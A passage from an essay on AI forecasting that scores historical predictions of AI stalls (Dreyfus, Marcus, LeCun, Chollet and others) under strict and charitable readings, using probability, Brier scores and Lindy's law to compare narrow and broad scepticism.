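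In August 2025 the blog post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* in Second Thoughts used the ARC puzzles to question the common claim that an LLM can pick up a new idea from a few examples in its prompt. LLMs could not handle ARC, and the post suggested that perhaps examples only reminded them of ideas they had already met in training. Eleven months later most of the evidence for that doubt had gone. The doubt may survive in part, because the laboratories can train on thousands of similar puzzles. In December 2025 the foundation reported that a Gemini model had used ARC's code for colours in its reasoning without being told the code.

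The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes the moves to the model and manages its memory. With a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI, the same model scored 99.9 per cent.

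Scaling without the new training raised scores much less. GPT-4.5, a very large model of the older kind that OpenAI released in February 2025, solved about 10 per cent of the original ARC puzzles and under 1 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Anyone who had predicted that ever-larger versions of GPT-3 would fail at ARC could therefore claim to have been right, provided that o3 did not count as a larger version of GPT-3.

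### Whether reasoning models and hybrids are still LLMs

Within days of o3's results, Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, and Chollet disagreed about what kind of system it was, though neither disputed the score. McAleese described it as just an LLM trained with reinforcement learning. Chollet thought it was a new sort of system, which appeared to search through possible lines of reasoning as a chess program searches through moves.

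LLMs that use tools raise the question more sharply. An LLM asked to multiply 4,817 by 9,263 can write a one-line program, have an ordinary interpreter run it, and read back 44,619,871. It can also write a proof in a formal language for a proof checker, which follows fixed rules of logic and either accepts the proof or reports the first faulty step. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He scored about 50 per cent on the public puzzles, compared with roughly 5 per cent for GPT-4o alone on a different set.

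The three ways of bounding an approach give different answers here.

If approaches are defined by formal class, the result depends on which class one picks. The theorem covers transformers that answer in one pass, which excludes reasoning models. But the class of transformers that produce one token after another is just as exact, and it includes both GPT-2 and o3, which work the same way after training.

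One could define LLMs by their mechanism, as networks that learn by predicting text. That definition would exclude reasoning models, because much of their skill comes from training with rewards. It would also exclude every chatbot since 2022, including ChatGPT, because all of them had further training on human judgements. A wider definition, networks that learn all their weights from data, includes reasoning models and excludes only the interpreters and proof checkers.

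If an approach is defined by its research community, all of these systems belong to the same approach. The same laboratories, and often the same people, build them and describe them as the next models in a series.

| Forecast | One-pass transformers | Networks trained only to predict text | Whatever the LLM laboratories build |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs will never learn that an object moves with its table (LeCun, 2022) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
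| Scaling is faltering on reasoning and common sense (Marcus, 2022) | Right about long chains of reasoning, wrong about common sense | The same | Wrong |
| LLMs are the wrong tool for new puzzles like ARC (Chollet, 2024) | Right so far | Right so far | Wrong |
| LLMs will no longer be the central component by 2030 (LeCun, 2025) | Arguably right already | Arguably right already | Open |

The forecasts in the middle of the table are right only if the approach is defined narrowly. The first forecast is wrong under any definition, because ordinary models of the kind it described gained the ability it ruled out.

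The forecasters' own words partly settle whether reasoning models belong to the approach they doubted. LeCun's formula applied to models that write one token after another, and reasoning models still do. Marcus wrote in 2018 about "deep learning", and he included DeepMind's Atari players, which had learned through reinforcement. A network that learns to reason from rewards is therefore the sort of system he was describing, and its success counts against his prediction. Chollet has a better case, because he had said in advance what he thought was missing, and o3 may have supplied something like it.

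Marcus has a real claim to have been right about systems with tools. He had recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods since at least 2001, and LLMs did become much more useful once they could run code. He cited o3 and Grok 4 as support for this approach in his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* in April 2026. He noted that much of the program around Claude Code's model is a single if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, which John McCarthy would have recognised at once.

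But Claude Code divides the work differently from the way Marcus proposed. In 2018 he wanted networks to handle perception and symbolic systems to handle inference and abstraction. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he proposed a "knowledge-driven" hybrid built around explicit models of how the world works. In Claude Code the network decides what the problem is, plans the work and writes the program. The symbolic part runs the program and has no explicit knowledge of the world to draw on. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the hybrid approach a starting point and not a panacea.

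His boundary between deep learning and hybrid systems has also been hard to pin down. In 2018 he cited Go as the kind of stable world where deep learning works best. In 2022 he counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it searches a tree of moves. The second description is accurate, and he was already arguing around 2018 that DeepMind's game programs had tree search built in. But if AlphaGo does not count as deep learning, his claim that "deep learning alone" will not suffice leaves out one of the approach's most famous successes and is much easier to defend.

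Changing one part of an AI system and keeping the rest can show which part matters. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which check their work with symbolic programs, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The models that reached gold-medal scores a year later worked in plain English without a proof checker or other tools, so the symbolic part was not essential there. On ARC-AGI-3, both the model and the harness mattered. New models raised the best score under the standard harness from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months, and changing the harness added another 37 percentage points.

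Some sceptics have changed their minds, at least a little, because of results of this kind. Early in 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6, a reasoning model, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

Marcus's forecast about AGI will be difficult to refute even if somebody builds AGI. The system will almost certainly be able to run code, since there would be no point in withholding that ability, and by his definition a system that can run code is a hybrid. To test the forecast as he meant it in 2018, somebody would have to measure how much the system could do without its tools.

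## Does the record favour the narrower predictions?

Dreyfus, Bar-Hillel and Chomsky look much better on one reading of their predictions than on another, as Marcus does, so a fair comparison of narrow and broad predictions has to score each of them on both readings.

A strict reading takes a forecast's words as first published, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend, so a forecast about the "digital computer" covers every digital computer. A charitable reading limits the forecast to what its author's reasons support, or to the mildest claim the words could reasonably mean.

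### Twenty-seven forecasts, scored twice

In the table below, a forecast is "right" if its date passed before any machine reached the target, or if somebody proved the limit. It "stands" if it has no date and no machine has refuted it. It is "wrong" if a machine within its scope has reached the target, and "open" if its date has not passed. The first eleven forecasts concern one approach and the other sixteen concern every approach. The table omits Lucas, Penrose and Searle because their arguments put no clear limit on how well a machine could perform.

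| Forecaster | Scope | Target ability | Horizon | Strict | Charitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomsky, 1957 | Statistical models | Telling grammatical nonsense from ungrammatical | None | Wrong | Stands, for models that count word pairs |
| Rosenblatt, 1958 | Perceptrons | Naming the object left of another | None | Stands | Stands |
| Shannon, 1963 | Simulated nerve nets | Spectacular results | 10 to 20 years | Right | Right |
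| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Perceptrons with capped inputs | Parity and connectedness | None | Right, by proof | Right, by proof |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Many-layered networks | Anything worthwhile | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Minsky and Schank, 1984 | Expert systems | Significant advances | None | Stands | Stands |
| Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning | Common-sense reasoning | None | Wrong | Wrong |
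| LeCun, 2022 | Models trained on text | Knowing that an object moves with its table | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2022 | Bigger deep-learning models | Large further gains in reasoning | "Already" | Wrong | Stands, for AGI by scaling alone |
| Chollet, 2024 | LLMs | New puzzles like ARC | None | Wrong | Stands, for LLMs before reasoning models |
| LeCun, 2025 | LLMs | Remaining the central component of AI | 2030 | Open | Open |
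| Poe, 1836 | Every machine | Playing chess | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Air Force study group, 1960 | Every machine | Much military thinking without people | 1980 | Right | Right |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Every program | Translating "The box was in the pen" and the like | None | Wrong | Stands, for hand-written knowledge |
| Taube, 1961 | Every machine | Translation | None | Wrong | Untestable, if it requires understanding |
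| Dreyfus, 1965 | Every digital computer | Chess | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Every digital computer | Ordinary language | None | Wrong | Stands, for explicit rules |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Every machine | Useful translation of scientific text | Near future | Right | Right |
| Levy, 1968 | Every computer | Beating him at chess | 1978 | Right | Right |
| Pierce, 1969 | Every machine | Typing whatever anyone says | None | Wrong | Right, as "far away" |
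| Three-quarters of Michie's respondents, 1972 | Every machine | Adult human intelligence | 1992 | Right | Right |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Every machine | General-purpose work | None | Wrong | Stands, for methods that rely on search |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Every chess-only program | Beating anyone at chess | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Kasparov, 1989 | Every machine | Beating him at chess | None | Wrong | Wrong |
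| Hut, 1997 | Every machine | Beating people at go | About 2097 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | Every machine | Dialogue outside restricted settings | None | Wrong | Stands, for dialogue "in its full generality" |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | Every machine | Anything like a human mind | Next few decades | Open | Open |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Hut said only that it "may" be a hundred years, but the table leaves out the "may" because no outcome could prove a prediction with that word wrong. Minsky and Papert's "sterile" is wrong even if they meant only that mathematicians would find nothing to prove about networks with many layers. Since 2018 several groups have proved that standard training will make a network fit its examples perfectly if the network is wide enough, though the networks in those theorems are much wider than practical ones.

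Nine verdicts change between the two readings, three about one approach (Chomsky, Marcus in 2022 and Chollet) and six about every approach (Bar-Hillel, Taube, Dreyfus on language, Pierce, Lighthill, and Landgrebe and Smith). The charitable reading favours the forecaster in all nine, but it also changes the scope of some forecasts. If Dreyfus meant only programs with explicit rules, his forecast was about one approach, and his entries belong with Rosenblatt's and Shannon's. The same goes for Bar-Hillel and Lighthill. A broad forecast that failed then becomes a narrow one that survived, and both changes make narrow forecasts look better.

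Lighthill's report shows how arbitrary the classification can be. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes it as an assessment of AI's prospects in the near future. On that reading, he made a broad forecast with a date, and it came true, whereas the table treats his forecast as narrow and undated. Both readings are charitable and neither makes him wrong, but the first supports the broad predictions and the second supports the narrow ones.

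| Scope and reading | Right | Stands | Wrong | Open or untestable | Not wrong, leaving out the open and untestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approach, strict | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| Every approach, strict | 4 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 4 of 15 |
| One approach, charitable | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 10 of 14 |
| Every approach, charitable | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 of 10 |

On a strict reading, 40 per cent of the narrow forecasts survived, against 27 per cent of the broad ones. On a charitable reading, the figures were 71 and 60 per cent. With so few entries, these gaps mean little. If somebody built a perceptron that could name the object left of the square, the strict figure for narrow forecasts would fall to 30 per cent. The gap is much larger if one reads doubts about a single approach charitably and doubts about machines in general strictly, since 7 of 10 narrow forecasts then survive and only 4 of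 15 broad ones. I suspect many people who retell this history mix the readings this way without noticing, because a complaint about "these programs" is easier to read sympathetically than one about "no machine ever".

Changing the grader can move a score by more than any of these gaps. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of forecasts for 2009 in a 1999 book. He commissioned investigations of his own record, one of which counted 127 of 147 predictions (86 per cent) as correct. Armstrong and colleagues recruited nine volunteers, who judged 172 statements from the book true or weakly true 42 per cent of the time. The software engineer Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, counts 7 per cent of the predictions behind the 86 per cent figure as correct.

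### Dates mattered more than scope

The strict verdicts show a much clearer pattern when sorted by whether the forecast had a deadline. Seven of the resolved forecasts had some kind of deadline, and five of those were right. The exceptions were Hut's and Marcus's in 2022. Of the 18 without a deadline, 15 were wrong, two stand, and one is a theorem. The pattern is sharpest among the broad forecasts, where four of the five with a deadline came true and all ten without one failed.

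The predictions about AI itself that failed mostly said "never". People who said that no machine would do something within ten or twenty years were usually right, at least between 1960 and 1992, when most of those deadlines fell. This is a large part of the answer to the claim that predictions about AI itself kept failing.

Setting a deadline did less to keep broad forecasts accurate once progress sped up. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva reached about 50 per cent that month. The forecast was broad because it covered any model anyone might build, and it looked about a year ahead. The same work reports a mid-2022 survey in which machine-learning experts expected it to be years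 before computers could write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT came out a few months later. Adding these two forecasts to the table would lower the score for broad forecasts with dates to four right out of seven.

### Why the narrow forecast can never be less probable

Suppose two sceptics consider the same target and the same deadline. The narrow sceptic says that hand-written rules will not reach it, and the broad sceptic says that nothing will. If the broad sceptic turns out to be right, the narrow one must be right as well, because rules cannot succeed when every approach fails. The narrow sceptic can also be right on occasions when the broad one is wrong. For any approach $i$, therefore,

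$$P(\text{no approach succeeds}) \;\le\; P(\text{approach } i \text{ fails}).$$

The prediction that one approach to AI will stall is always at least as likely to be true as the prediction that AI as a whole will stall, because the second implies the first. This follows from logic, whatever the evidence about AI. The same is true of cancer drugs and racehorses. For example, "this horse will lose" is always at least as likely as "every horse will fail to finish".

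The difference can be large. Imagine ten approaches to some task, each with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by the deadline, and suppose that the success of one has no bearing on the others. A forecast that any particular approach will fail has a 90 per cent chance of coming true. The forecast that all ten will fail has a chance of

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If people made narrow and broad forecasts about many such tasks, nine in ten of the narrow ones and about one in three of the broad ones would come true. A historian might conclude that the narrow sceptics understood AI better, even though none of the forecasters in the example had any understanding of it.

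The approaches to a real task are not independent, because something may block them all. Perhaps computers are too slow for any method, or the money runs out everywhere at once. Let the chance of such a common barrier be 30 per cent, and keep each approach's overall chance of success at 10 per cent. An approach can then succeed only in the 70 per cent of cases without a barrier, so its chance in those cases must be $0.1/0.7$, or about 14 per cent. The chance that all ten fail is

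$$0.3 + 0.7\left(1 - \frac{0.1}{0.7}\right)^{10} \approx 0.45.$$

The barrier raises the broad forecast from 35 per cent to 45 and leaves the narrow one at 90. The gap narrows further as the barrier becomes more likely. It disappears when the barrier's probability reaches 90 per cent, because each approach is then certain to succeed if there is no barrier, so they all succeed or fail together.

The inequality applies only when the target and the deadline are the same. "No program made of rules will win at chess by 2100" was always less likely to be true than "no machine will win at chess by next week". The narrow sceptic's advantage also depends on which approach they doubt. Suppose one leading approach has a 40 per cent chance of success and nine minor ones have 5 per cent each, all independent. A sceptic of one minor approach then has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a sceptic of the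 leading approach has 60 per cent, and a sceptic of all ten has about 38 per cent. Marcus and LeCun both doubted the leading approach of their day, so they ran a greater risk of being wrong than someone who dismissed a little-used method.

If the odds in the first example were realistic, the narrow forecasts in the table would have done far better than 4 out of 10. Forecasters may rarely bother to doubt an approach that has no prospects. People may also still remember the doubts about neural networks and statistics because those approaches later succeeded.

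### Scoring a forecast by what it risked

The share of forecasts that come true is a poor measure of skill, because a forecaster can raise it by making safe forecasts. Someone who predicted that each approach since 1956 would not produce a machine with general human intelligence within five years would have an excellent record by most definitions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, makes this point about its own forecasts for the coming year. It notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well but tell readers nothing, and most of its forecasts were about unusual events. Of its 59 forecasts from 2018 to 2024, it counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a success rate of 53 per cent counting only full hits.

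Information theory gives a way to measure how much a correct forecast was worth. If a forecast had a probability $p$ of coming true, its success is worth

$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}.$$

Calling a fair coin correctly scores one bit. With the numbers above, a correct narrow forecast scores 0.15 bits and a correct broad one scores 1.52. The broad forecast scores exactly ten times as much because predicting that all ten independent approaches will fail is the same as making all ten narrow forecasts at once. With the common barrier, the broad forecast scores 1.15 bits, about seven and a half times as much as a narrow one.

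Marcus claimed that all seven of his forecasts for 2024 came true. One was that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make confidently. Few people expected a solution within a year, so his correct forecast provided only a small fraction of a bit of information.

Bits awarded for hits alone would reward recklessness, so a fair score must also penalise misses. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does this simply. If a forecaster gives an event probability $q$, the score is $(q-1)^2$ when the event happens and $q^2$ when it doesn't, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Two imaginary forecasters show how it can disagree with the hit rate:

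| | Narrow sceptic | Broad sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each forecast comes true, on general grounds | 90% | 35% |
| Probability the sceptic gives it | 100% | 70% |
| Forecasts that come true, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Score for always giving the general chance | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The narrow sceptic has the better hit rate and the lower Brier score, but did slightly worse than someone who gave every forecast a 90 per cent probability. The broad sceptic beat the equivalent constant forecast by a fair margin, and so showed some skill. Comparing the two raw scores would be misleading because the narrow sceptic had easier questions.

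Nobody can do this calculation properly for the 27 forecasts, because hardly any of the forecasters gave a probability and nobody knows what the odds were in 1965. Their tone does suggest how confident they were, though. Luu records his confidence in a forecast when he makes it, so that he can check later how often he is right at each level, and he judges others by the confidence they express. For example, Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, ridiculed Google's aim of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot as so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job over it, and Gemini reached 750 million. Luu argues that even one miss at that level of confidence would show severe overconfidence.

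The Brier score partly supports his view, since it gives a forecaster who is certain and wrong the maximum penalty of 1. A score in bits is harsher, because the penalty is infinite when an event that somebody called impossible happens. Taken literally, Kasparov's "never" earned a penalty that no number of good forecasts could offset. A forecaster who gave a MATH score above 20 per cent a 2 per cent chance would lose 5.6 bits when it happened, which good forecasts could offset.

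### Forecasts that can only fail

A prediction that a machine will never reach some target can be proved wrong but never confirmed, so its record can only get worse. Suppose a machine has a 2 per cent chance of reaching the target each year. The prediction then has an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten years and a 30 per cent chance of surviving sixty. Dreyfus's claims have had about sixty years to fail and Chollet's about two, so a difference between their records would reflect the claims' ages more than either man's judgement.

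Narrow claims without dates also have the advantage that researchers stop testing them. When an approach stalls, money and people go elsewhere, whereas a claim about every machine is tested again each time somebody builds a better one by any method. Companies have spent billions of dollars on LLMs, but nobody has spent that much on translation by hand-written rules, so the claim that rules would never translate well has been tested less than the claim that no machine would. I think the claim about rules would hold up if it were tested as much, but the fact that nobody has refuted it is weaker evidence than it seems.

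A forecaster can also repeat the same short-term forecast. According to Luu, Zitron said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that LLMs could not improve further for fundamental reasons. In December 2024 he described generative AI products as "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said that the models were basically the same as a year earlier. Kurzweil did the reverse, predicting very fast progress and moving the date later when it didn't arrive. Counting every repetition would make a few persistent people responsible for many of the misses, while counting each person once would give Zitron's many failed forecasts the same weight as Hut's single one.

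Luu also excludes forecasts that cannot fail. Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. A Reddit user counted this as a failed prediction of collapse. Luu disagrees, but doesn't count it as a success either, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

### Approaches that got their names afterwards

A forecast that one approach to AI will stall needs a definition of that approach, and people defined the most famous failed approach late. The philosopher John Haugeland coined "good old-fashioned AI" in 1985. Dreyfus had no such label when he wrote his 1965 paper, and the programs he examined were most of what AI then was, which may be why he wrote "digital computer". Reading this as "symbolic AI" is probably fair to Dreyfus, but it uses a category that others shaped after seeing twenty more years of results.

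Some forecasts are formulated only in retrospect. Armstrong and colleagues drew a forecast about symbolic AI from Searle's 1980 paper and count it as correct because the field moved away from that approach. They allow that an author might disagree with a forecast extracted in this way. If a table listed this one as "Searle, 1980", it would appear as a narrow success from that year, although nobody had put the forecast into words until 2014.

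People also tend to stop counting successful programs as part of the approach that produced them. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A*, a method of finding the shortest route, which they had developed for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A* is symbolic AI by any definition, and navigation software today plans routes with relatives of it. Yet few people would mention it when asked whether symbolic AI stalled. If an approach is still blamed for its failures but no longer credited with its successes, a forecast that it would stall will look more accurate every year without any new evidence.

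Hindsight bias tends to make people see past events as inevitable and remember their own forecasts as better than they were. Armstrong and colleagues therefore try to judge each prediction by what people knew at the time. They think a reasonable person in 1965 would have found Dreyfus's analysis somewhat implausible, since he was an outsider with no relevant expertise contradicting the experts. He was still right about a good deal. Muehlhauser, who admires Dreyfus's paper, concedes that he can never know what it would have been like to read it without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

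### Quotations are not a sample

The 27 forecasts in the table are ones that people wrote down and others thought worth repeating, and both steps favour some forecasts over others. People repeat "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" because a machine later beat the man who said it, but they don't quote a computer scientist who correctly said in 1972 that human-level AI would take more than 20 years.

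There is no rule about whether a survey counts as one forecast or many, and the choice affects the result. Michie's survey has one row, but about 50 of its 67 respondents expected to wait more than 20 years. If each of those 50 had a row, 53 of the 64 settled broad forecasts would be right on a strict reading, or 83 per cent instead of 27.

A later poll would have a different effect. In 2006, many prominent researchers attended AI@50, a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reviews earlier polls of experts, reports that 50 people there, or 41 per cent, answered "never" when asked how soon machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The poll therefore produced 50 field-wide forecasts from people who had not volunteered them. None has been refuted so far, and none can ever be confirmed,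 because "never" has no end date.

People who volunteer a forecast differ from people who answer a survey. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements about when human-level AI will arrive with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than the statements, and the rest gave similar dates. One would expect this if people mostly publish their more exciting opinions, such as surprisingly early dates. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications in AI gave no view on how quickly machines would reach human level. He thinks it possible that most early researchers were more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. If so, any forecasts they had would have been broad, tied to dates and mostly correct.

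Some quotations may be inaccurate. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser lists several errors in the same article, including the name "Ronald Turing". Histories of AI often use the quotation as an example of the claims sceptics disputed. If it was invented, sceptics deserve little credit for being right about it.

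The sceptics also differed in what they doubted. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) separates those who accept long-range forecasting but dispute the rates or the models from stronger sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, who doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead. Boden's position isn't a prediction that AI will stall, so it would be unfair to score it as one.

### What the existing collections record

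A proper test would need a large collection of forecasts gathered by a fixed rule, with each forecast's scope recorded by someone who did not know its outcome. None of the collections mentioned here meets these conditions.

The closest equivalent for recent forecasts covers only Gary Marcus. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's newsletter posts and score them as of March 2026. Including every testable claim removes the bias towards memorable ones, and Marcus was more often right than wrong on the claims that could be checked. But LLMs were scoring claims about LLMs, and in a discussion that frontpage reproduces, davegoldblatt admitted he had no clean answer to that problem. A commenter there said Marcus's accuracy had improved because he criticised LLMs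 where most people already agreed and kept his larger claims too vague to fail. If so, many of his correct claims would each be worth only a fraction of a bit, in the terms used above.

The best-known collection contains 257 predictions and was used in a 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues. Their statistical analysis covers only the 95 predictions that give a date for AI and reduces each to a single median year, so it can't include predictions that AI will never arrive. It doesn't record whether a forecast concerns one approach or all of them. It also can't show whether doubts about perceptrons or expert systems proved correct, because it only covers predictions about AI in general.

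AI Impacts later revised the set of 95 dated predictions, leaving 65. The revised set can record one kind of stall forecast, since it treats a statement such as "AI will not be here by 2080" as giving a year before which AI is unlikely. But the editors removed entries that did not seem to be about general AI, so they would probably have removed a forecast about the limits of one method. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He also warns that much of the collection was compiled without access to the original sources, and that later accounts often differed from the originals he checked.

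## From the stall of one approach to the stall of the field

People often pass from doubting one approach to doubting AI as a whole without noticing the step. The current version of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence by 2040.
2. No other approach will reach it by 2040.
3. Therefore no machine will have human-level intelligence by 2040.

The argument is valid, but people who make it usually leave out the second premise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks LLMs will never reach AGI, complained in 2025 that many people seem to believe either that LLMs will reach it within a couple of years or that the whole idea is hype. Neither group allows for another approach reaching AGI in 2035.

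In terms of probability,

$$P(\text{nothing succeeds}) = P(\text{LLMs fail}) \times P(\text{nothing else succeeds} \mid \text{LLMs fail}).$$

Suppose a sceptic is 80 per cent sure that LLMs will fail, and thinks that if they do, another approach has an even chance of succeeding by 2040. The chance that nothing succeeds by then is 40 per cent. Becoming certain that LLMs will fail would raise this only to 50 per cent, whereas a change of mind about the other approaches could move it anywhere between 0 and 80. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the prospects of other approaches, although sceptics argue mainly about LLMs.

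LeCun and Marcus don't infer that AI will stall from the stall of one approach, since each recommends a successor. Marcus answers "Probably so" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, which supports the premise that the current approach will stall, but he doesn't say there how long the shift would take.

### How long earlier successors took

The history of AI offers some evidence about the second premise. In four well-known cases, one approach stalled, or seemed to, and another took over.

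| Stalled approach | Signs of a stall | Successor | First described | In wide use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | By 1969 | Networks trained by backpropagation | 1974 | 1986 | 5 to 17 years |
| Expert systems | 1987 | Deep learning | 1986 | 2012 | 0 to 25 years |
| Statistical translation | About 2011 | Neural translation | 2014 | 2016 | 3 to 5 years |
| Larger pretraining runs | Late 2024 | Reasoning models | September 2024 | 2025 | Under a year |

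All of these dates are debatable. Perceptrons had already disappointed people before Minsky and Papert's book came out, and some expert systems stayed in use after their market collapsed. The date for statistical translation is the year Church judged that the easy cases were nearly used up, but Google kept using the method for another five years. Deep learning is also only loosely the successor to expert systems. Statistical methods took over much of the work of finding patterns in data from about 1990, and counting them as the successor shortens the wait from 25 years to about three.

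The waits between new approaches seem to be getting shorter, but the differences between successive approaches seem to be getting smaller too. A reasoning model is an LLM with further training, whereas a deep network has almost nothing in common with a list of if-then rules. Recent changes may look frequent partly because people still remember the small ones.

Four cases are very few, and people chose them knowing how they ended. An approach gets into such a table only if a successor turned up, so the table leaves out any stall that is still going on. Such stalls are easy to find outside AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. The SR-71 spy plane set that record in 1976 and still holds it. Engineers already knew how to go faster, since the rocket-powered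 X-15, which a bomber carried into the air, had flown twice as fast in 1967, but nobody wanted the extra speed enough to pay for it.

The wait for a particular ability can also be much longer than the wait for a new approach. McCarthy and others had formulated the problem of giving computers common sense by the end of the 1950s, but no program made much general progress on it until LLMs did around 2020. Several new approaches came and went in those sixty years. Someone predicting when machines will reach a certain ability should therefore measure the wait for that ability.

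### Alexander's estimate

In the May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander responds to people who say that AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He assumes for the sake of argument that it does need one, and asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. He compares approaches to AI to species on an evolutionary tree. If LeCun is right, AGI will be a form of deep learning but not an LLM, so its branch split from that of LLMs around 2017, when the transformer appeared. If the branches split before modern deep learning, they did so around 2010.

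Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things like technologies and ideas tend to last about as long again as they already have. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an advance of the same size, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, he expects to wait sixteen years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within about five.

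These numbers follow from a simple formula. If an approach has lasted $t$ years, the chance that its equal appears within $x$ more years is

$$P = \frac{x}{t+x}.$$

With $t = 9$, three years give 3/12, or 25 per cent, and nine years give 9/18, or 50 per cent.

To derive the formula, suppose that the approach will last $T$ years in all before its equal appears, and that somebody looks at it at a random moment in that period, $t$ years after the start. The fraction $t/T$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The equal appears within $x$ more years if $T$ is no more than $t+x$, which means that the fraction is at least $t/(t+x)$. The chance of that is

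$$1 - \frac{t}{t+x} = \frac{x}{t+x}.$$

Alexander explains the idea with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt much sooner. By the formula, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is about one in 900 million for the first and 86 per cent for the second.

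The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version of this reasoning in 1993. He had used it in 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, to estimate a 50% chance that the wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

Alexander's figures support his argument against people who dismiss AGI because it needs a new paradigm, since a 25 per cent chance within three to five years is too large to dismiss. The same formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that an advance equal to the transformer takes more than 27 years, which is longer than any wait in the table above. Someone who expects a long stall can therefore use Alexander's method and still give that outcome a fair probability.

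### What the estimate assumes

One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that Alexander was doing statistics with a single data point. Another found it strange that the estimate grows with time. Someone might correctly expect the transformer's successor in eight years, but if they applied the rule again seven years later, they would expect to wait another fifteen. A third reader defended this by comparing it to a video game in which defeated enemies occasionally drop a rare item. A player who doesn't know how rare the item is should expect a longer wait the longer they have gone without one.

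The objector accepted this but pointed out that the formula is right only for someone with no idea of the usual timescale, and nobody is that ignorant about AI. By Lindy's law, a passenger who has waited 17 minutes for a bus would have an even chance of waiting at least 17 more. But if the buses come every 20 minutes, the passenger should expect one in about three. The objector thought that advances in AI had been coming at shorter and shorter intervals, so the next one should come sooner than the formula implies.

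Alexander's own list of landmarks can be used to test the formula. The landmarks are the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024). In 1976, nine years after the first landmark, the formula would have given an even chance of the next by 1985. The next came in 2010, and the formula would have given a 21 per cent chance of a wait at least that long. In 2014 it would have given an even chance of another landmark by 2018, and the transformer arrived in 2017. These results are unremarkable, and they depend on which landmarks are listed. Adding backpropagation in 1986, for example, would split the 43-year gap between the first two into 19 years and 24.

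The list also shows that the estimate depends heavily on which advances count as equals. If reasoning models were as big an advance as the transformer, $t$ would be two years in 2026 and the formula would give an even chance of another such advance by 2028. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the same problem with the rule in general, which gives no guidance on how to define the thing whose age is being measured.

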